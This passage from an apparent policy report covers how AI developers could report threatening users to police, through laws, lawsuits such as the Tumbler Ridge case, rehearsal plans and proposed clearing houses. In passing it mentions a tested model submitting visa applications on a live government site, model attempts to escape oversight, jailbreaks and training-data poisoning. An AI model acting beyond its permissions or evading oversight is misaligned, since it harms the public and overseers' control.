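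The argument for coverage seems stronger for threats that users type, because the user provided the information and the company has kept it in his chat history. It is weaker for a service that deletes each conversation as soon as it ends. No court appears to have settled the point, and companies that break the Act can face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, so a developer with European users would be wise to report as though Article 18 applies. If it doesn't, the developer can usually still rely on the grounds for voluntary disclosure in European privacy law.

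Article 18 would also cover a plan to poison someone, or a cyberattack on a hospital that endangers patients. Stealing a company's customer records would not normally qualify, because it doesn't threaten anyone's life or safety. Virus research that is legal where the scientist works wouldn't qualify either, even if it worries a reviewer, unless there is reason to suspect a crime.

The Act doesn't make companies search for threats. It prohibits EU countries from imposing a general duty to monitor users, and its preamble says that Article 18 provides no legal basis for profiling people to find possible crimes. The Act leaves open whether a company is "aware" of a message that its software has flagged but nobody has read. A developer that leaves flagged messages unread therefore can't be sure that it has avoided the duty to report.

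### The AI Incident Reporting Act

A bill in the US Congress and another in Canada would add duties. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the US bill, H.R. 9477, in the House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report certain events to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that they had occurred. The Secretary would decide which models and developers the law covers, and would have to require faster reports when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

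Most of the reportable events concern the model, such as its attempts to escape human oversight, theft of its weights, or an ability to help people carry out major cyberattacks or build chemical, biological or explosive weapons. The bill also covers near misses, where serious harm was likely but something other than the developer's safeguards prevented it.

Suppose a chatbot gives a novice workable instructions for a biological weapon, and he fails only because a supplier refuses his order. The developer would have to report this, because its safeguards did not stop him. If the chatbot had refused to help, the developer would probably have nothing to report, even if he had said he wanted to kill thousands of people. The bill also has no category for shootings, so it wouldn't have required a report about the Tumbler Ridge account.

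OpenAI did not report any of the ChatGPT users who asked about poisons and biological weapons. The bill H.R. 9477 might have required the company to report that its model could give them detailed answers, if those answers posed a serious risk to public safety.

Police could then learn about a dangerous user indirectly. A report must include any "known or suspected threat actor", and the Commerce Department may share it with law enforcement and intelligence agencies. But the bill doesn't require the developer to contact the police or the department to pass the report on. It also doesn't expressly override the Stored Communications Act, so a developer could have to identify a suspect but still need a legal basis for disclosing the suspect's messages.

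To encourage companies to be candid, the bill would generally prevent anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. Victims could still sue over the same events using other evidence. A developer that failed to report could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million for each day of the violation.

If the bill passed, it might not replace the state deadlines. California and New York can each let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The bill's seven-day deadline is shorter than California's usual limit but longer than New York's 72 hours.

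### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would regulate large social media and chatbot services and create a Digital Safety Commission to supervise them.

The bill doesn't require companies to tell the police about threats, but section 17 of the text published by the Parliament of Canada would require the new commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should" notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, and would explain what information to send and how to send it.

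| Part of the bill | What a chatbot company would have to do |
|---|---|
| Section 12 | Nothing in the Act requires it to search proactively for harmful content |
| Section 51 | Interrupt the conversation if a user expresses an intention to harm themselves or someone else, and direct them to a crisis service where they can reach a person |
| Section 52 | Follow any later regulations on handling those emergencies |
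| Section 58 | Tell the commission what criteria it uses for notifying police, "if any", and how many times it notified them, which agencies it told and in what circumstances |

The words "if any" mean that a company could comply without having criteria for contacting the police. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* summarises a chatbot company's duty to act responsibly as reducing harmful content, reducing harmful behaviour by the chatbot, and providing emergency measures in a crisis. The summary doesn't include notifying the police.

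Section 52 could change this by letting regulations prescribe measures for situations in which a user says he intends to kill or seriously injure someone. A call to the police could arguably be one of those measures, so developers have reason to follow the regulations as well as the bill.

The proposed guidelines would still fit the Tumbler Ridge case better than OpenAI's test did in June 2025. "Reasonable grounds to suspect" requires less certainty than a credible risk, and section 17 doesn't require the attack to be imminent. If guidelines with that standard had existed, the employees who wanted to alert the RCMP could have cited them when arguing with their leaders.

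The reporting rules would also make companies easier to compare. Each would have to publish a safety plan that included its criteria and the number of times it had notified the police, unless publishing that number could prejudice an investigation. Companies would give the commission the circumstances of each notification but leave them out of the public version. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) puts the maximum fine for offences under the bill at 5% of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

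On 5 December 2026, the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee with one day of public testimony left, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The committee will consider amendments in the new year, and the bill must then pass its remaining stages in the House and the Senate. Debate has focused on a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and on the definition of hate speech, so the section on notifying police may pass with little scrutiny.

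The police guidelines would take longer still, because the commission doesn't exist yet. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition member who said that, by the government's own estimate, appointing the commission and issuing rules or guidance would take 12 to 18 months or more. If the bill became law in June 2027, the guidelines would come between June and December 2028, or later.

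### The Tarasoff rule

A court could impose a duty to report before any of these bills becomes law. Lawyers for the Tumbler Ridge victims rely on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a California case about a psychotherapist.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. Poddar didn't name her, but the psychologist could have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, and they held him briefly but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

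The law doesn't usually make people responsible for stopping someone else's crime, but it makes an exception for people who have a special relationship with the attacker or the victim. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist has such a relationship with a patient. A therapist who concludes, or by the standards of the profession should conclude, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else.

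Later law narrowed the rule. In 1980 the same court decided that a county had no duty to warn about a youth who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, because there was no identifiable victim. California's legislature then limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a "reasonably identifiable" victim. A therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

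### British Columbia's lawsuit

On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in California. Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, counted this as the 38th Tumbler Ridge case against the company in that court. The new suit's eight claims have the same headings, in the same order, as the first eight claims in a lawsuit that a victim's family filed in April.

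The province's main claim is that OpenAI negligently failed to warn the police. According to the complaint, reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, but the company's leaders declined. OpenAI has disputed the families' similar account of how it made the decision. The province also alleges that OpenAI carelessly let someone it had banned for violent misuse use ChatGPT again, and that it publicly took on the task of detecting and referring threats but did it carelessly. The province further accuses the company of aiding the attack, failing to warn users and the public about known risks, and designing its product badly.

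The province wants to recover what it spent after the shooting, including the cost of policing, health care, and demolishing and replacing the school, but it hasn't given a figure. It may not recover this money even if OpenAI had a duty to call the police, because US courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services. Sharma suggested that the province called the costs "extraordinary" in its complaint to prepare for that defence. The families don't face the same obstacle, so their cases may be a better test of whether OpenAI had a duty to call the police.

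As of late September, OpenAI had not responded to the substance of the claims in any of the Tumbler Ridge cases. It said it would do so in the appropriate forum, which it considers British Columbia. A change of court could matter a great deal because *Tarasoff* is not binding in Canada.

### Whether a chatbot company is like a therapist

Chatbot companies do resemble therapists in some ways. Some people confide in a chatbot as they would in a therapist, and the company may be the only one that knows what they have said. It can also act on the danger easily, by making a phone call. If the province can prove its account of June 2025, in which OpenAI's reviewers read the messages and considered the risk credible, it will be harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen violence.

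But a therapist is trained to assess patients and usually meets them in person. OpenAI's reviewers read text from a few of its hundreds of millions of users and have no professional standard for judging when someone is dangerous. Courts have also been reluctant to find a special relationship between a website and all its users. The requirement for an identifiable victim is another problem, because public accounts of Van Rootselaar's messages don't mention a named target. The province may be able to avoid that problem by arguing that OpenAI should have warned the police, who wouldn't have needed a victim's name to visit her.

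The plaintiffs must also show that a warning would have made a difference, which OpenAI can dispute because the RCMP already knew Van Rootselaar.

The court could hold that a company must act once its own trained staff have concluded that a user presents a serious danger. This narrow duty seems easier to justify than a general duty to detect dangerous users. It would fit the alleged facts, and it wouldn't make OpenAI responsible for every violent conversation on its service. But it could also encourage companies to review fewer conversations, or to stop reviewers from writing down what they think. A court could limit this by asking what a careful company should have concluded, as courts do for therapists under *Tarasoff*. Canada's proposed guidelines could become evidence of that standard even if they aren't legally binding.

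In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people. The accused gunman had used ChatGPT before the attack, and the investigation centres on whether its answers helped him.

The claim about OpenAI's public undertaking matters to any developer that publishes a referral policy, because a company that promises to report certain threats and then handles them carelessly may have helped a victim's lawyers. A company would do better to promise only what its staff can do consistently, and to keep records showing that they did it. If it promised nothing, users and the police would be unable to tell what it does with a threat.

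## Setting up government contacts, and how long it takes

Two days after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI asked the government of British Columbia how to contact the RCMP. meadowlakeNOW's *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported that the company had met provincial officials the day after the shooting, in a meeting planned before the attack. OpenAI therefore already had contacts in the provincial government, but it still needed help reaching the police.

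The introduction probably came quickly because everyone involved knew how serious the matter was. A developer trying to prevent an attack can't count on that understanding, because the officer who answers may never have heard of the company and may not know why it is calling about a user's chatbot messages.

### What to have in place before the first urgent case

The table lists what a developer needs, what tends to go wrong without it, and how a reviewer, such as an auditor or a board member, could check that it works.

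| What to set up | What goes wrong without it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Named contacts at each agency, with deputies | The report waits in the inbox of someone who has left or is on holiday | Phone the contact and the deputy without warning |
| An out-of-hours number at both ends | A threat made on Friday night waits until Monday | Call both numbers at 2 a.m. on a Sunday |
| An agreed report format | The agency has to call back for basic facts, or misjudges the urgency | Give an officer a sample report and ask what they would do first |
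| A secure way to send sensitive files | Staff email hazardous text in a hurry, or can't send it at all | Send a harmless file and confirm that the right person opened it |
| Staff with security clearance, where needed | The agency can't explain what it already knows about a suspect or a foreign programme | Ask which agency sponsored each clearance and whether it is still active |
| Legal sign-off | Lawyers debate whether disclosure is lawful while the danger grows | Read the signed rules and look for likely cases that they leave open |
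| Contacts abroad | Staff search for the right police force during an emergency | Pick a country with many users and ask the person on duty whom they would call |
| A rehearsal | The first real case exposes the faults | Read the record of the last exercise and check that someone fixed what failed |

Parts of the setup depend on the agency as much as on the developer. A developer can write a contact list in an afternoon, but the people on it still have to agree to receive its reports. The developer should ask each contact to confirm in writing which kinds of cases they want, how they want to receive them, and who covers for them when they are away. It should also ask what they will do with a report that should have gone to another agency.

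The out-of-hours number has to reach someone with the authority to approve a report. Anthropic took from a Friday afternoon to the following Tuesday morning to report the August threat to San Francisco police. The public account doesn't explain why it took that long, but a report can easily be delayed over a weekend if the night reviewer needs approval from someone who isn't answering.

Legal sign-off works best when lawyers approve types of cases in advance. For example, they might agree that the duty investigator can send the relevant messages to police whenever a user threatens to kill someone within days. The investigator would then need to call a lawyer only about cases these approvals don't cover.

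A developer may be able to send sensitive files by adapting a system it already has. Agencies submit their legal requests to OpenAI through an online portal called Kodex, according to the company's *Trust & transparency* page. A developer with a similar portal could ask whether the portal can also send files to officers whose identity it has already checked. If it can't, the developer can still hand-deliver the few files that contain hazardous detail.

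Security clearances take the longest to get, but they matter least at the start because employees can send reports without them. An employee needs a clearance to hear classified information in return, such as whether an intelligence agency already knows about a network of accounts. An American company needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor its clearances. Its cleared staff also need access to a room approved for reading or discussing classified material.

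### How a rehearsal finds faults

Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional developer in the earlier examples, rehearses a poisoning case with its local FBI office. Both sides know the exercise will happen this month, but the staff on duty don't know the date. Every call and document begins with the word "exercise", and Larkfield doesn't use emergency lines.

| Time on Sunday | What happens | Fault |
|---|---|---|
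| 2:00 a.m. | A reviewer receives the invented conversation | None |
| 2:15 a.m. | The duty investigator decides to refer it | None |
| 2:20 a.m. | The investigator phones the field office, where the operator can't find Larkfield on any list | The coordinator had told only one colleague about the arrangement |
| 3:35 a.m. | The coordinator calls back and asks for the chatbot's replies | The call took 75 minutes to reach the right person |
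| 3:50 a.m. | Larkfield can't unlock the encrypted drive | Only one employee knows the password, and she is asleep |

The exercise exposed problems that Larkfield might not have noticed in its written plan. Larkfield can now give a second employee the password and ask the field office to add Larkfield's name to the operators' instructions. It should then rehearse again, because the second attempt might reveal a problem later in the process, such as a drive that won't open on the FBI's computers.

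A later exercise could involve a 16-year-old. In July 2026 OpenAI began notifying parents who use its parental controls when it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A parent who is notified might lock up a gun, but might also confront the teenager before the police arrive. The timing matters even more if the teenager has threatened the parent. A developer that sends these notices automatically should decide whether its duty investigator can hold one back while calling the police.

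### The contact OpenAI promised Canada

OpenAI's promise to Canada is the best-documented attempt by an AI developer to set up a police contact, but most of the work is not on the public record.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 February | The Tumbler Ridge shooting |
| 11 February | OpenAI meets provincial officials |
| 12 February | OpenAI asks the province for the RCMP's contact details |
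| 21 February | The RCMP confirms that OpenAI contacted it after the shooting |
| 24 February | Federal ministers ask OpenAI for a direct contact with Canadian police |
| 26 February | OpenAI promises in writing to establish "direct points of contact" |
| 10 April | A press report lists the RCMP contact among the measures OpenAI has promised |
| Around the time of Sam Altman's April apology | A press report says that OpenAI has created a direct channel with police |

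The province passed OpenAI's request to its director of policing and law-enforcement services, who put the company in touch with the RCMP, according to a statement from the premier's office quoted in The Post Millennial's *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter's ChatGPT history*. The statement doesn't give the time of the first call, but it must have come within nine days of the request, because the RCMP had confirmed the contact by 21 February.

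Staff Sergeant Kris Clark confirmed in *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) that police had been contacted about the shooting. He said this five days before OpenAI promised a permanent arrangement, so his statement is not evidence that the company kept its promise.

In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that the contacts would let OpenAI send information "expeditiously" when it referred cases of possible violence. She didn't give a deadline or name a police force. On 10 April, Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols*, still described the RCMP contact as a promise. In its report on Altman's apology, the German broadcaster DW wrote that OpenAI had said it "had created a direct contact channel with police".

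If DW's report is right, OpenAI set up the contact within about nine weeks of promising it, and possibly much sooner. The RCMP doesn't appear to have confirmed publicly that the channel exists, when it opened, or whether anyone has used it. OpenAI didn't mention the Canadian contact when it described its referral process on 28 April.

It is also unclear how much of Canada the channel covers. The RCMP polices Tumbler Ridge, but Ontario and Quebec have provincial forces, and cities such as Toronto and Montreal have municipal ones. O'Leary promised contacts with Canadian law enforcement "authorities", in the plural. If the company has only an RCMP contact, a report about someone in Toronto would still have to reach the city's police.

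Canada's AI safety institute may know more. Karadeglija reported that it had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was preparing a report on them. The institute could check whether the protocols name a contact and a deputy, but it would have to ask the RCMP or watch a test call to find out whether someone answers.

No AI developer appears to have published how long it took to set up a full escalation pathway. Setting up one contact in Canada took at most nine weeks, with federal ministers pressing the company to act. A developer that calls an agency before any disaster might wait longer.

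### How long older channels took

Three older channels give a better idea of how long it takes to move from a first arrangement to routine use.

The CyberTipline had the quickest start. The US government and internet companies announced plans for it in December 1997, and NCMEC launched it in March 1998. NCMEC had existed since 1984 and ran a telephone hotline, so it already had some relations with police. In October 1998 Congress required internet providers to report child pornography to law enforcement agencies that the Attorney General would choose. Congress didn't make the CyberTipline the recipient until November 1999. It replaced that law with the more detailed section 2258A in 2008, and in 2024 it was still changing which offences companies must report.

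The industry centres for sharing information about cyberattacks started more slowly. A presidential commission proposed them in October 1997, and in May 1998 President Clinton's directive on critical infrastructure, PDD-63, encouraged companies to set them up. Banks and other financial firms opened the first centre under the directive in October 1999. In April 2001, Congress's audit office reported that the FBI's infrastructure protection centre had developed a two-way partnership with only one of the four industry centres then operating, the one for electricity. Congress did not give companies broad legal protection for sharing information until 2015, and has since extended it through short renewals.

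In December 2016, four competitors, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube, announced a shared database of digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. They founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in June 2017. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and copies of the video spread faster than the companies could remove them. The forum then created an emergency procedure, which it first used in October 2019, after a shooting in Halle, Germany.

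| Channel | First plan | Start | Later sign of a working channel | Time from plan to that sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberTipline | December 1997 | March 1998 | Congress sends companies' reports to it in November 1999 | Nearly 2 years |
| Industry sharing centres | October 1997 | October 1999 | Only one of four has a two-way partnership with the FBI's centre by April 2001 | More than 3 years for the others |
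| Counter-terrorism forum | December 2016 | June 2017 | First use of its emergency procedure in October 2019 | Nearly 3 years |

All three had to do more than a single developer does, because they needed new organisations, shared databases or new laws. The forum also mostly connects companies with one another, not with the police. A developer that joins an existing FBI or CISA system should be able to move faster. But each channel opened well before it worked properly, so a developer should expect more work after its first meeting with an agency.

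Even an established channel can fall behind. The CyberTipline first topped a million reports in a year in 2014, and it received about 36 million in 2023. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that police struggled to tell which reports to investigate first.

### When one contact is too few

Suppose a single officer had received all of OpenAI's roughly 200 referrals from July to September 2026, about 15 a week, and needed half a day for each. The officer could handle 10 a week. After 13 weeks, about 70 reports would be waiting, and a new one would wait seven weeks. A second officer would double the capacity to 20 a week and prevent a lasting backlog.

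The same officer could easily have handled the 15 to 30 referrals that OpenAI reportedly used to make in a year. Referrals can increase enough from one year to the next to overwhelm a contact, so a developer should tell its contacts how many reports it expects to send, and warn them before it lowers its referral threshold or installs a more sensitive detector.

A review of old cases could also cause a sudden rush of referrals. On 5 March, Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP. If such a review produced 100 referrals, the officer in the example would need 10 weeks to read them, even with no new cases.

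Reviewers might also find more cases through new safeguards. Bot Mutiny reported in October that OpenAI planned to let ChatGPT end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and might temporarily pause an account after this happened several times. Reviewers would have good reason to look at the paused accounts, and might refer some of them.

The developer and the agency can keep urgent cases from being delayed by handling them separately. The developer's staff could phone the agency about anyone who may be in danger within days, and send the other cases in a weekly batch, with the most serious first. The agency can then measure how long it takes to open a routine report, and ask for more staff or fewer reports before the delay reaches several weeks.

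### A schedule for a model due in six months

Suppose Larkfield has no reporting pathway yet and plans to release a more capable model in 26 weeks. Its scientists suspect that the model could help people make biological weapons or break into networks, but the decisive tests won't finish until week 21.

Every duration in the table is an assumption, given in weeks. The nine weeks for US contacts is the Canadian upper limit, which may not apply to American agencies. The last two columns show the latest week each step can start for Larkfield to finish by the release.

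| Step | Can start after | Low | High | Latest start if all goes quickly | Latest start if all goes slowly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name an owner and write down who decides | Now | 1 | 3 | Week 16 | 2 weeks ago |
| 2. Get legal sign-off | Step 1 | 2 | 8 | Week 18 | Week 2 |
| 3. Find US contacts and deputies | Step 1 | 3 | 9 | Week 17 | Week 1 |
| 4. Agree the report format and secure transfer | Steps 2 and 3 | 3 | 10 | Week 20 | Week 10 |
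| 5. Recruit and train staff for nights and weekends | Step 1 | 4 | 14 | Week 19 | Week 6 |
| 6. Find contacts abroad | Step 2 | 4 | 12 | Week 22 | Week 14 |
| 7. Hold the first rehearsal | Steps 4 and 5 | 1 | 2 | Week 23 | Week 20 |
| 8. Fix the faults and rehearse again | Step 7 | 2 | 4 | Week 24 | Week 22 |
| 9. Get security clearances | Step 3 | 16 | 52 | Week 10 | 26 weeks ago |

Once Larkfield has named an owner, the legal work, the search for US contacts and the recruitment can happen at the same time. The search for contacts abroad can overlap with the work on the report format. The first eight steps would take 20 to 62 weeks if done one at a time.

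Getting clearances would take the longest, at 20 to 64 weeks in all. This includes naming an owner, finding a US contact to sponsor the clearances and getting them approved. Larkfield can make referrals without clearances, so it should start the process early but not make the release depend on it.

Without clearances, the longest chain runs through the owner, the US contacts, the report format and the two rehearsals:

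- Low estimate: 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 2 = 10 weeks
- High estimate: 3 + 9 + 10 + 2 + 4 = 28 weeks

If Larkfield starts today and everything goes slowly, the pathway will be ready two weeks after the release. If it waits for the test results in week 21, it will have five weeks before the release for work that takes at least 10. The model will then be in public use for at least five weeks before the pathway is ready, or 23 weeks on the high estimates.

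Larkfield therefore has to start most of the work before it knows whether the model is dangerous. Even if everything goes quickly, it must name the owner, begin the legal work, approach US agencies, draft the report format and recruit staff before week 21. If things go slowly, it must also start looking for contacts abroad and begin the first rehearsal before then. Only the repairs and the second rehearsal can wait for the results.

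Most of the preparation would be useful even if the tests show that the unreleased model is harmless, because Larkfield's current model already has users who might threaten someone or attack a network. Larkfield would, however, have trained people and taken up officials' time partly for a danger that didn't appear. It can approach the agencies about its current users without revealing anything about the unreleased model. The clearances are harder to justify before the test results are in, and an agency may refuse to sponsor them for a company that has never sent it a case.

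To make up the two weeks, Larkfield should shorten the longest chain. It could give the agencies a draft report form at the first meeting and deliver hazardous files by hand until they agree on a permanent system. If that cut the fourth step from 10 weeks to 6, the whole chain would take 24 weeks on the high estimates. Finding contacts faster would then save only one more week, because recruitment, training and the two rehearsals would still take 23 weeks. If Larkfield is still late, it can delay the release, or limit the riskiest abilities to verified customers until it passes the second rehearsal.

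Larkfield should also be able to report someone in the meantime. By the end of the first week, it can write a one-page interim plan with the phone numbers of the nearest FBI field office and the local police, the names of two employees who may call them, and a lawyer's mobile number. Staff could use the plan that same night, though it would be slow and clumsy in a complicated case.

### What a smaller developer can do

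A company with 12 employees can't keep a biologist, a lawyer and an investigator on duty every night, but it can assign two people to share the out-of-hours phone, pay an outside lawyer to approve simple rules for emergencies, and introduce itself to the nearest FBI field office. It can reach the weapons coordinator and the agents who handle cyberattacks through that office. If it has few foreign users, it can rely on the FBI for contacts abroad and wait to seek security clearances until an agency suggests them.

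The company would need five to 11 weeks, assuming one week to choose the two people, three to nine weeks to find contacts while the lawyer works in parallel, and one week for a telephone rehearsal. It could do the rehearsal in an hour by asking the contact what they would want to know about an invented case, then calling the out-of-hours number to see who answers.

Many small companies build their products on a larger developer's model. Both companies may see the same dangerous conversation, and each may assume that the other will report it. The small company knows the customer's name and billing details, while the larger one probably has trained reviewers and established contacts. They should agree in their contract on who calls the police, how the small company can reach the larger one's reviewers at night, and what user data they may exchange. If they can't reach each other in an emergency,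 each should call the police and mention the other so that the police can connect the reports.

Several small developers could also share the cost of a biologist or security firm to answer urgent questions, as long as each developer asks its lawyer what the specialist may see. The specialist can often judge how dangerous a model's answer is without knowing who the user is, so the developer can remove the user's name and personal details before asking.

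## Proposals for a central body to receive threat reports

If 10 AI developers each need a contact at eight agencies, they have to maintain 80 relationships. A central clearing house would reduce that to 18, one for each developer and each agency. Its staff could also notice when several companies report what looks like the same group.

Researchers have proposed several clearing houses for AI, and the US government has begun to build its own. But most of the designs would collect reports about dangerous models, software flaws or accidents, not dangerous users. A developer could take part in nearly all of them and still have to call the FBI about a user who wants to poison someone.

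### Reports about what a model can do

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early-warning system with three roles. A "finder", such as a developer or an outside researcher, discovers that a model can do something hazardous and tells a "coordinator" inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can act on them. A short version, the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, gives the example of a developer whose unreleased model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. With enough warning, defenders could fix vulnerable systems before the public gets the model.

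Some reports would be mandatory and others voluntary. Congress would choose the coordinator and strengthen the reporting requirements, and either Congress or the president would name a lead agency for each type of threat. A channel for reports about users would also need lead agencies, because a coordinator that receives a poisoning case at night has to know which agency will handle it.

O'Brien and colleagues also warned that a vague definition of what to report can lead companies to report too much if they fear being punished for not reporting, or too little if they are unsure whether the law protects them.

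The plan relied on reporting rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also relied on the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department body that later became CAISI and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Developers may hesitate to send sensitive reports to a coordinator if they suspect political staff will read them.

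In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for reports of AI failures, accidents and security breaches. They asked where a whistleblower inside an AI company would go. The OpenAI employees who wanted to alert Canadian police in 2025 faced a similar question, but this hub might not have helped them, because ChatGPT had not malfunctioned and their concern was the user.

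### What the US government has started

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the Department of Homeland Security to work with CAISI and the National Cyber Director's office to create an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). Banks, hospitals and water companies already have such centres.

In February 2026 the AI centre was still in development. A CISA official said the government didn't want to duplicate what private companies might already have, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CISA's Nick Andersen gave another reason for the slow pace in Cybersecurity Dive, saying he wanted to "get that relationship right" with industry. The centre had apparently not opened by early December 2026.

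Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, wanted such a centre to help protect AI models. If someone planted malicious text in public code that several developers use for training, the first developer to notice could warn the rest. That would be valuable, but it again concerns attacks on AI companies rather than threats from their customers.

The White House launched a different clearing house, Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026. The Treasury manages it, with help from CISA and the Defense Department. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) describes its role as coordinating the discovery and repair of software flaws in critical infrastructure with the help of advanced AI. Taking part is voluntary, and the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) stressed that the executive order behind it does not require AI models to be licensed. CyberScoop reported at the launch that Gold Eagle was already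 receiving information about flaws. A developer that sees an attacker discover a new flaw could report the flaw to Gold Eagle, but would still need the FBI to investigate the attacker.

A third effort began in October, after Anthropic told the government that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to build a reporting system. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day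 clock*).

Jailbreak reports could overlap with reports about users. If someone tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a toxin, the developer has a faulty safeguard and perhaps a dangerous customer. Officials could use the new system to ask developers to report both, but they have not said that they will.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risks, including biosecurity (Gold, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, 2026). In November its members discussed standards for reporting safety incidents but adopted none. One of its three subcommittees deals with law enforcement (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026) and would be a natural place to discuss referrals.

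There has been little sign of a central body so far. In December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to dates for five safety measures, none of which is a channel for reporting threats. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them as an internal safety team, an outside auditor, a plan for technical controls, minimum standards for those controls, and a review by independent board members. CISA, which has the most experience of warning companies about attacks, has been missing from public discussion of the task force, according to Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*.

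### A channel for classified information

An AI developer may know that a foreign institute is asking suspicious questions about a virus, while an intelligence agency may know that the same institute has bought unusual equipment. Each has only part of the evidence, and secrecy rules stop the agency from sharing its part with most of the developer's staff.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, July 2026) proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center to combine information from AI developers and government agencies. Developers would supply suspicious patterns of use, risky prompts and answers, and findings about what their models can do. Agencies would supply intelligence about who is trying to build weapons and how. The centre would have secure rooms and computers, and would start with biological threats, because companies and agencies already have more ways to share information about cyberattacks.

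Few company employees would see the most secret material, because clearances are slow and Hersman expects only US citizens to get them. The centre could give employees without clearance a single briefing on one subject, or a less secret version of a document with the sensitive parts removed. Companies and the government would share the costs and lend each other staff.

Hersman also pointed out that export-control law can make it safer for a developer not to report a threat. If its scientists find that a model gives controlled weapons information, reporting this to the wrong person could be an offence. A formal centre could settle who may receive such reports.

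Companies would still refer threats to law enforcement themselves. They would not send the centre identifiable user logs, and a firewall would stop the government from using the shared data for punitive regulation or law enforcement. These limits should make companies more candid, but they would also stop the centre from referring a case itself if its analysts realised that three companies had described the same would-be poisoner. The rules should therefore allow the centre, from the start, to tell each company that others have seen the pattern, so that the companies can make their own referrals to the FBI.

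### Sharing between developers

A user banned by one company may move to another. In the mosquito-virus case that Anthropic reported, the operators' software used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could see the grant application that these requests belonged to, but the competitor might have seen only scattered biology questions. A warning from Anthropic would help the competitor's reviewers recognise the project, and they might have records of the questions that Anthropic never saw.

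The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that several leading AI developers founded in 2023, is a channel for such warnings. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities of their models. Its members fund it, and it has no power to investigate. The Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists secure sharing networks among the safeguards against biological misuse, but warns that privacy, the law, commercial secrets and a lack of trust can hinder sharing.

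The Stored Communications Act lets a developer give a competitor a suspect's email address or the addresses of his relay servers, but generally not his messages. The Act's definition of "contents" includes a message's meaning, so a summary of what a named user asked may also count as contents. A developer would be safer sending only the account details, or describing the pattern of activity without linking it to anyone.

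Sharing reports can also spread one company's mistake to the others. If every company bans whoever the first one bans, a virologist whom one reviewer misjudged could lose access to all the leading models in a day. Technology companies share warnings about child abusers through a programme called Lantern, but each company treats a warning as a lead and checks its own services before acting. AI developers could do the same. Deciding separately would also reduce the antitrust risk of competitors jointly refusing a customer.

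The table compares these designs with the CyberTipline.

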